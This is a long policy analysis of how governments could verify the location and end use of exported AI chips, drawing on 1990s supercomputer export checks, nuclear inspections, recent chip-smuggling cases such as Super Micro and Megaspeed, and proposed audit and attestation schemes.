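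Apart from the legal question, the official still has to rule out the possibility that the subsidiary runs a recommender system by day and trains a language model by night. If it trained a language model on the 300 chips for eight hours every night at 40% utilisation, it would use about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. The bills would be the same, because the subsidiary pays for the chips whatever they compute.

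Power readings might not be conclusive, because recommender systems need training too. A classifier could look for more detailed differences. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites one that was 95% accurate in telling apart AI workloads that used ten different model architectures, but warns that researchers had mostly generated the test workloads themselves. Some recommender systems also closely resemble language models, because they predict a shopper's next purchase from earlier ones much as a language model predicts the next word.

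Somebody would probably have to examine the system's code or data to find out what it is. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that cloud providers can't currently verify such details in any other way, and that they don't normally look at customers' data without permission. Even the code might not show whether the system is commercial, because software that ranks products for shoppers could rank suspects for a police force if it were given different data.

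## How well have checks on end use worked so far?

Inspectors have been fairly good at confirming that a machine is where its buyer said it would be, but poor at establishing what it is used for. The evidence in known violations has mostly shown who held the goods or where they went. The closest precedent for checking AI chips dates from the late 1990s, when American officials had to visit exported supercomputers.

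### Visits to high-performance computers

In 1996, the US government stopped requiring licences for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian buyers, and left exporters to judge which buyers were civilian. The next year, exporters shipped several machines without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. In November 1997, Congress responded by requiring the Commerce Department to visit every computer exported to any of 50 countries of concern if it could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. The department had to verify that the right user was using the computer for the intended purpose.

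The General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's audit agency was then called, examined the first year of visits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives these figures:

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| 15 other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
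| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounts for most of the gap. It cited sovereignty in refusing visits to 105 machines that had arrived before its June 1998 arrangement with Washington. Another 82 arrived later but without the Chinese end-user certificates that the arrangement called for, because American rules didn't yet require exporters to get them.

Commerce reported that all 104 completed visits were favourable, but that total left out a check in which officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers on to a military user. Commerce didn't count that check as completed because it was still investigating.

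"Favourable" also meant only that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the licence or exemption. How much 104 such results are worth depends on how often a visit would expose misuse. If a share *m* of buyers misuse their machines and a visit exposes misuse with probability *d*, then:

chance that *n* random visits all look clean = (1 − *m* × *d*)^*n*

If visits always caught misuse, 104 clean visits would be strong evidence that under 3% of buyers were cheating. But if a visit caught misuse only one time in ten, the same results would be compatible with 28% of them cheating. The visits also weren't a random sample, since they left out nearly all of China.

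Commerce sensibly told the visitors to record the computer's serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access and why, and notice whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. GAO nevertheless warned that "there are limitations to determining end-use". A visitor who sees a computer forecasting the weather can't tell from that what it simulated the day before.

Later reviews suggest that the problem wasn't confined to computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) counted 26,340 licences for dual-use goods in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, of which 28% were for countries of concern. Commerce completed 428 checks after shipment, according to FreightWaves, a logistics news service. That is about 6% of the licences for countries of concern, or 1.6% of the total. GAO found that officials often didn't check the licence conditions and lacked the technical training to assess compliance.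 The results also had little influence on later licensing decisions.

Commerce then created a category of "validated end users", foreign companies approved to receive certain goods without individual licences or mandatory checks after shipment. These companies agreed to allow on-site reviews, but according to eWeek, GAO found that the US had no agreement with China on conducting them.

Commerce had warned in 1999 that visiting every computer would soon become impossible as machines got faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had no analysis showing when this would happen. The prediction now looks right. One H100 chip can perform about 500,000 times the number of operations per second set as the 1997 threshold, though the two figures assume numbers of different bit lengths. Officials could conceivably have visited each of the 390 computers, but one data centre can now hold thousands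 of far faster chips.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors had better access and instruments than the Commerce Department, yet they missed Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in the late 1980s. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to an approach that relied on mechanical inspections of individual facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked material that Iraq had declared, so Iraq could pass inspections while working on a bomb with undeclared equipment. The scale of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War.

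The IAEA then moved towards a *state-level approach*. It considers a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities and adjusts its inspections to fit, rather than assessing each facility separately. An unusual import or an undeclared building can matter as much as a discrepancy in a facility's inventory of nuclear material.

Part of the nuclear method carries over to chips. Inspectors compare a declared inventory with a sample of what they can count, and they can apply the same bookkeeping to either:

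amount unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a data centre began the year with 2,000 H100s, received 50 and shipped out 20, it should have 2,030. An inspector who can find only 1,970 has a reason to ask about the other 60. The lesson from Iraq also applies, because even a perfect count at a declared data centre would not detect chips in an undeclared one.

But this bookkeeping doesn't work for checking how chips are used. Uranium that an operator hasn't used or shipped is still in the store when the inspector arrives, and can be weighed. In a month, 2,000 chips supply 1.44 million chip-hours, whether they sit idle, answer a bank's customers or train a model for an army. Those hours can't be stored, so an inspector who arrives later has nothing to check unless someone made a trustworthy record at the time.

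Enrichment also leaves physical traces, so inspectors can wipe surfaces in a building and look for particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. But once an operator deletes an AI model and its logs, the chips that trained it look the same as the chips around them. A state-level approach to AI would therefore have to rely even more than the nuclear one does on outside information, such as electricity bills, imports and company records.

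### The dummy servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

*Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports that the indictment alleges a company in south-east Asia placed the orders and supplied false documents, and a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The $2.5 billion in headlines about the case is the approximate value of all the servers the south-east Asian company allegedly bought in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server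 diversion case*. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

The men allegedly used crude methods to deceive inspectors, filling a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and using hair dryers to move labels and serial-number stickers. The manufacturer sent an auditor, but he was allegedly enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for while Sun sent photographs and videos of the replicas. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that in December 2025 Sun helped stage dummies again and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to see the servers. Avellar and Grunewald also note an allegation that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

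Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, fraud and obstruction of justice. His plea doesn't prove the case against the others. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Chang is a fugitive and that Liaw pleaded not guilty, with his trial set for 2 November. There don't seem to be any reports of a verdict.

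If the allegations are true, the inspections failed at the easier task of confirming that the goods were there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone who accompanies the inspectors, examining labels for tampering and testing that the equipment works. The last check would have been the hardest to evade. An officer who picked a server at random and asked for a signed reply from its chips would have exposed a dummy at once, because a dummy has no key to sign with.

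### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is less settled, because nobody has faced charges. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* calls the company Nvidia's largest customer in south-east Asia and puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at around $2 billion. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a partner in November 2023. Jensen Huang later testified that Nvidia had vetted Megaspeed's engineering ability, financing, land, power and customer commitments, which came from Alibaba. In January 2024, Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to an Alibaba unit, which Washington allowed at the time.

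The Commerce Department opened an investigation later that year after noticing suspicious activity. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* summarises the official account. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

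Sales to Megaspeed continued despite an open investigation. The Business Times reports that the company increased its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a wider licence requirement was due to begin. A check made a year after the first suspicion may help a prosecutor, but the chips could have been moved by then.

Journalists have since published evidence that some chips were moved. LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions a discrepancy of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's shipments and Nvidia's reports to the American authorities. In The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), an unnamed Indonesian official says police searched the company's local arm at the FBI's request and found racks, apparently never unpacked, but no AI processors. He also says investigators believe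 much of the hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet. Neither report proves smuggling. Record-keeping errors or chips in storage could explain part of the discrepancy, and the official's account of the route to China is second-hand.

The most concrete evidence comes from filings by companies in China that pledged servers as security for loans and listed the serial numbers. According to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*, The New York Times matched these numbers with the makers' records and traced nearly 400 servers to three companies with links to Alice Huang. At eight chips per server, that is roughly 3,200 chips. Most of the chips were H100s and H200s, but 28 of the servers contained Blackwell chips, which the US does not let companies export to China. Bloomberg used the same technique on a rack of Blackwell chips that a company in Shanghai had pledged for a loan of about $14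 million. A public warranty database identified the rack's maker, but the documents didn't show how the rack had reached the site, according to Gupta's *Nvidia Blackwell servers identified at Shanghai data center*.

This is good evidence because a borrower has a strong reason to describe its collateral accurately to a bank. But it concerns companies connected to Megaspeed, not Megaspeed itself. LB.ua says Bloomberg had no proof that Megaspeed shipped the equipment to the Shanghai data centre.

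Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that Alice Huang has had no role there since then. Singapore's police found too little evidence to act against her over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Jensen Huang told congressional investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By December 2026, the US position was that there was a "significant risk" that Megaspeed was involved in diversion, which is short of a finding.

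### What exposed these cases

The violations and suspected violations came to light in quite different ways, and none of them involved testing a model.

| Case | What the evidence indicates | Main evidence | Would a model's test scores have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported computers, 1998 | A distributor apparently sold two machines to a military user | An official check | No, the question was who had the machines |
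| Huawei's AI processor | It contained dies made by TSMC | A laboratory teardown | No |
| Super Micro indictment | Servers allegedly went to China while replicas stood in for them | Includes camera footage of the relabelling | No, but asking a server to run anything would have exposed a replica |
| Servers in China with links to Alice Huang | Nearly 400 servers reached three companies there | Serial numbers in loan filings | No |

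The Megaspeed case shows why scores would add little. At the time, Alibaba could lawfully rent Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia, but Megaspeed needed a licence to send the same chips to Shanghai. A model that Alibaba trained in either place would get the same score.

Performance data could still have prompted an investigation, for example if a Chinese developer's model seemed to need far more chips than the developer was known to have. But estimates of training compute are so uncertain that such comparisons would produce many false leads, and investigators would need serial numbers or shipping records to find the chips.

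The record is also biased towards smuggling. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* quotes an official count of 17 defendants in six investigations, all concerning alleged chip smuggling. Smuggling leaves behind crates, labels and invoices, but an authorised buyer who kept every chip in its rack and used some of them to design weapons would leave no such evidence. The lack of such cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often this happens. The procurement documents that pointed to military use of DeepSeek's models do at least concern use, but they don't identify any chips.

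### Would the proposed end-use checks do better?

Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to *line-of-business cross-checks*, which compare a customer's declared use with public records. The rating means that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone could defeat the checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using auditors with local expertise, because some countries' records are hard to obtain and customers can falsify the copies they submit. They also suggest limiting the checks to customers whose computing exceeds a certain amount, and think the checks suit countries where the risk of diversion is low.

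The Megaspeed case supports the low rating because the company's declared use matched its business. It was a cloud company that said it wanted chips to rent out, and it had a large customer lined up.

The 1997 law is a more favourable precedent, though for a different kind of check. Exporters had to give notice of sales to supposedly civilian buyers, and government agencies had ten days to object. Between February 1998 and March 1999, they objected to 101 of 938 proposed sales. Commerce approved 16 of these, denied 6 and returned the other 79 applications without action, which in effect blocked them. Nine of the proposed sales were to buyers that had previously received computers without a licence. GAO took this as a sign that the process worked, while Commerce pointed out that the nine were only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports.

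The agencies noticed things that a comparison of business records would probably miss, although their objections don't prove that the buyers would have misused the computers. The US arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications organisations because its officials believed that these had close ties to the military. A telecommunications company's purchase of a powerful computer looks normal in business records, and an exporter or a private auditor might not know about the company's connections.

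*Provisioning audits* of cloud providers are rated medium, meaning that they give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around them. The provider would compile the figures itself and report them twice a year. No export-control agency uses such audits yet, so they have no track record.

An audit of this kind might have raised an alarm in Indonesia. Chips that nobody installs produce no usage logs and earn no rent. If 50,000 chips were missing, a company pretending to rent them out full time at an assumed rate of $2 per chip per hour would have to invent about $72 million of income a month. It could instead claim that the data centre was still under construction, which would be believable for a while but easy to check with a visit.

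The audit would then have found a problem with the chips' location, even though Avellar and Grunewald class the audit as a check on end use. If all the chips had been in place and Alibaba had been renting them, the logs would have shown how much computing Alibaba received, but not what its models were for.

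## Who would run such checks, and would companies and governments accept them?

BIS has the strongest legal powers to run combined checks but lacks the resources to do most of the work itself. It would need help from auditors, chip makers or other governments, all of which have their own interests. Companies would want their secrets protected, and China already suspects that American chips contain back doors. Lawyers also disagree about how far BIS's powers over rented computing go.

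### Who holds the records

The official asking about the Malaysian data centre would need records from many organisations, most of which have no duty to send them to her.

| Record | Who holds it | Who else can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of materials | Refiners, mostly in China | MOFCOM, if it inspects them |
| Manufacture of the chip | Foundry and chip maker | Some buyers, and BIS in summary form |
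| Export shipment | Exporter | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs |
| Resale | Distributors and resellers | Usually nobody |
| Chips in the building | Data centre operator | Usually nobody |
| Customers and their owners | Data centre operator | The chip supplier, and BIS on request |
| Computing used | Cloud provider | Each customer, through its own bills |
| Model test results | Developers and evaluators | Everyone, if published |

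The Commerce Department comes closest to having both kinds of data, because it includes BIS, which can see export filings, and CAISI, which tests models. But CAISI's results don't show which models run in a particular data centre. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the government keeps export filings from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. A private auditor therefore couldn't compare the filings with a data centre's inventory unless BIS set up a secure way to share them.

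The inventory may not exist, since American record-keeping rules don't generally require one. Avellar and Grunewald mention an exception for approved data centres, which had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS abolished that programme in its November rule, according to Holland & Knight. The same rule made it more important to know who was using the chips.

The most practical legal way to check a foreign data centre is with the operator's consent. When an operator needs a licence for new chips, BIS can require access to the operator's inventory and logs as a condition. BIS can't set that condition for the 2,000 H100s already in Malaysia until the operator wants more chips or changes how it uses the ones it has. US law applies to foreign companies that resell American chips, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS could trace the chips through those companies' records without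 formal cooperation between governments.

Even American cloud companies may hesitate to volunteer what they know. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, which would let them report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give companies "legal clarity", which suggests that some fear liability now. The bill concerns reports to the government, so two cloud companies that wanted to share information about a common customer might need separate legal protection, like the provision that lets American banks exchange information about suspected money laundering.

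### BIS and its resources

Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave a gap. In the Super Micro case, servers worth more than that allegedly went to China within a few weeks.

The number of chips would also make checks difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. They would fill 440 data centres the size of the Malaysian one. Commerce completed only 428 checks after shipment in the three years covered by GAO's 2004 review.

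Avellar and Grunewald want companies to upload their documents to a BIS platform, where language models could do much of the reviewing. The platform would compare customer reports with licences and shipment records, then flag missing or inconsistent reports for an official. This should save a lot of staff time, but forged documents that agree with one another could still pass, so someone would still have to inspect the racks in person.

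BIS has no commercial stake in the outcome, but it faces political pressure. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, about a year after handing over the case, the department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

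The newspaper also found that the approved Chinese buyers and server assemblers included firms tied to blacklisted companies or military suppliers. It isn't clear whether officials missed those ties or knew about them and approved the firms anyway. If they knew, better verification would not have changed the decision.

There are signs of disagreement inside the government too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule, which the bureau now has to enforce, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule at all.

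### Accredited auditors and the chip maker

Private auditors could do much of this work for BIS, and their numbers could grow with exports because companies would pay for them. No system for accrediting them exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a list of approved auditors, who would report on each customer's owners, sites, intended use and warning signs in a standard format that software can read.

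An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. To reduce this risk, BIS could choose the auditor, collect the fee itself, and re-inspect some sites. If it rechecked a random 5%, an auditor who falsified 20 reports would have a 64% chance of having at least one rechecked. Auditors also lack an agency's legal powers and intelligence sources, so they see mostly what the client shows them.

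Nvidia knows far more about its own chips. It issues their certificates, keeps sales records and runs the location tool it is making compulsory for some customers. But it earns its money by selling chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia isn't liable for what happens after a distributor resells the chips unless it knew the reseller meant to divert them. This gives it little reason to investigate closely, although BIS guidance forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

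Political pressure has made Nvidia stricter. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reports that Nvidia has formed a board committee on national security and export controls. Citing CNBC, it adds that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. That limit doesn't match the law. If the Malaysian operator rented 900 of its 2,000 H100s to restricted companies, it would be under Nvidia's limit at 45%, but well over BIS's threshold of 758 chips. Nvidia also can't account for AMD's chips, which count towards the same threshold.

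### An international body

An international inspectorate could in principle combine records that the American and Chinese governments would not give each other. Chinese refiners could report on materials and American companies on chips, and the inspectorate would tell each government only whether the reports agreed. No such body exists for AI chips. The nearest model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, depends on states' cooperation and missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme.

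China would also have little reason to join a body that enforced American export controls against it. It might join one that checked whether both countries were meeting their obligations, but the two governments would first have to agree on what those obligations were.

### G42's framework in Abu Dhabi

The operator could also build the monitoring system itself, under government supervision. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) reported in February that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, planned such a system to ease American fears that China could get access to the chips through Gulf states. In a statement, G42 presents the plan as a model for partner countries in Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply chain initiative that the United Arab Emirates has joined.

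The framework is unusual because it is meant to cover how chips are used as well as where they are. G42 promises a "common operating picture", a continuous view of where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The chips would operate in what G42 calls a Regulated Technology Environment, developed with guidance from both governments. This environment includes staff screening, access controls, logging and the separation of regulated equipment. G42 also plans to track computing cryptographically, down to individual tokens.

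Token counts could show how much work a model does, but not what the work is for. G42 doesn't explain how the system would determine whether a use is authorised, and its announcement doesn't mention capability tests. The company says it intends to develop and implement the framework, but there don't seem to be any published results.

G42 had a strong commercial reason to make the offer. In October 2025, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that the company was relying on its security measures while its licences for advanced Nvidia chips were unresolved. G42 later received approval. A company release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, says that the regulated environment will govern how G42 deploys the chips and was approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

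A company that could lose its supply of chips has a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to report good news. The framework's value will therefore depend on whether American officials can inspect the raw logs and the racks rather than just G42's summary.

### Protecting weights, customers and suppliers

Developers don't want anyone to copy their weights, and cloud companies and chip makers don't want rivals to learn who their customers and suppliers are. The usual reply is that a verifier can learn a result without seeing the data behind it. This is fairly convincing for weights, because a test run in protected hardware can output only a score.

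Comparing lists is harder when neither side will show its own. Suppose the official wants to know whether any serial numbers in a data centre match a list of missing chips. Exchanging hashes of the numbers wouldn't keep them secret. If a serial number had ten digits, somebody with a good graphics card could hash all 10 billion possibilities in seconds. A better method is *private set intersection*, in which the two sides scramble their entries with secret keys and the comparison reveals only the matches. The official still wouldn't know whether the operator had entered a truthful list.

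Results can also leak information if the regulator can ask unlimited questions. One answer about whether a named company rents chips reveals little, but the regulator could reconstruct the operator's whole customer list by asking about one company after another. The operator would therefore want to limit the number of questions.

This protection works best when there is no alarm, because after an alarm somebody has to examine the records. If most alarms concern honest operators, as in the earlier example, BIS would mostly be asking honest companies to disclose more. They could reasonably insist on knowing beforehand who would see their records and for how long.

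### Back doors and trust in foreign hardware

China objects to monitoring for a different reason. TRT World reports that the country's top cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could act as back doors that give Americans access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this. Security specialists say engineers can build a safe location check, but China would still have to trust that an American company had done so.

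Open designs would help somewhat. If Nvidia published the source code of its location software, Chinese engineers could compile it themselves and check that the result matched the software on the chip. They couldn't check the chip itself this way, because it has tens of billions of transistors and its design is proprietary.

It would be easier to put the checking in a separate, simpler device. An inspector could bring ten identical devices and let the data centre choose nine at random to take apart before using the tenth. If one device contained a hidden transmitter, the data centre's engineers would have a 90% chance of finding it, assuming they would recognise it when they saw it. If all ten contained one, the engineers would find it in the first device they opened.

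Each side could also build its own verifier to a shared public design and feed both devices the same data. If the outputs matched, neither side would have to trust the other's processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposed monitoring the traffic in and out of a data centre without a jointly trusted processor. Attestation would still require trust in Nvidia, because an H100's signature depends on the company's keys and certificates.

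The governments of Malaysia and its neighbours could have similar worries and less power to refuse. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Such threats may persuade a government to admit inspectors, but a government that gives way under pressure has little reason to tell them about any building they don't know about.

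### Does BIS have the power to regulate rented computing?

The legal dispute is over whether the November rule regulates chips or a service. BIS can argue that the chips are clearly subject to export controls, and that the regulations already treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. On that reading, renting the Malaysian chips to a new kind of customer can require a licence even though they do not move.

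That argument is harder to make because BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. BIS then issued the rule without those powers.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could license remote access to controlled items and impose penalties, as it does for exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). According to Mint, the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

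Congress may settle the question through another bill. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence bill, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, backs those provisions. If they become law, they could put BIS on much firmer legal ground, depending on the final wording.

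A new law might not settle whether past rentals were legal. BIS says that some rentals to Chinese companies have violated its rules since 2023. National Law Review objects that the 2023 text restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but didn't expressly include computing delivered as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". A data centre that follows BIS's advice to disclose past rentals would be admitting to a violation, even though a court might later decide that the rentals were legal.

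Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it applies in the meantime. If a court struck down the controls on rented computing, BIS would lose its main reason for demanding information about a data centre's customers, but it could still check where the chips were.

### Location, user or use?

Some policymakers would control only where chips are and who owns them, and Congress is leaning this way. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren said chips leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China whatever the buyer wanted them for. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent.

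The best argument for this position is that nobody can yet check use well. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based location checks as highly effective and not invasive, but give their only non-invasive check on use a low rating. A rule that officials can't enforce also favours companies willing to lie. But location rules block harmless buyers in China and don't stop harmful work in permitted countries.

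The November rule goes further by controlling users according to where they are headquartered. Headquarters location is a crude proxy for use, but officials can check it against company registers. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough customer checks as moderately effective, because complex ownership can defeat them.

Supporters of use-based rules would rather permit more trade and check what happens afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much misuse the checks prevent. Ignoring the cost of the checks, a regulator should allow a class of sales if:

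*m* × (1 − *d*) × *H* < *B*

Here *m* is the share of buyers who would misuse the chips, *d* is the chance of stopping them in time, *H* is the harm from one misuse and *B* is the benefit of one sale. Suppose 2% of buyers would misuse the chips. If checks stopped 10% of those buyers in time, the sales would be worthwhile as long as the harm from one misuse was less than about 56 times the benefit of one sale. If checks stopped 80%, the limit would rise to 250 times. Better checks therefore strengthen the case for trade in ordinary chips and small clusters, but they might not be enough for a use that could kill thousands of people.

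BIS could also combine the approaches by keeping location and ownership rules as the default and exempting buyers that supply good evidence of use, such as signed tests, complete logs and access for inspectors. The buyer would then bear the burden of proof. BIS already has a similar exemption for recommender systems, though it requires much weaker evidence.

Avellar and Grunewald give another reason to develop the checks. They think states may eventually need agreements on AI safety, and that export controls are a chance to test the necessary methods while getting some immediate benefit. This argument is persuasive for the technology, since governments would learn its costs and error rates before relying on it for something as important as a treaty.

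The argument is less persuasive on the politics. American export checks apply to chips abroad and are aimed mainly at China, whereas an agreement between the two countries would probably require inspections in American data centres as well. US companies that accept location checks on their foreign customers haven't agreed to such inspections. If China came to see verification as a way to enforce American sanctions, it might refuse the same equipment when a treaty called for it.
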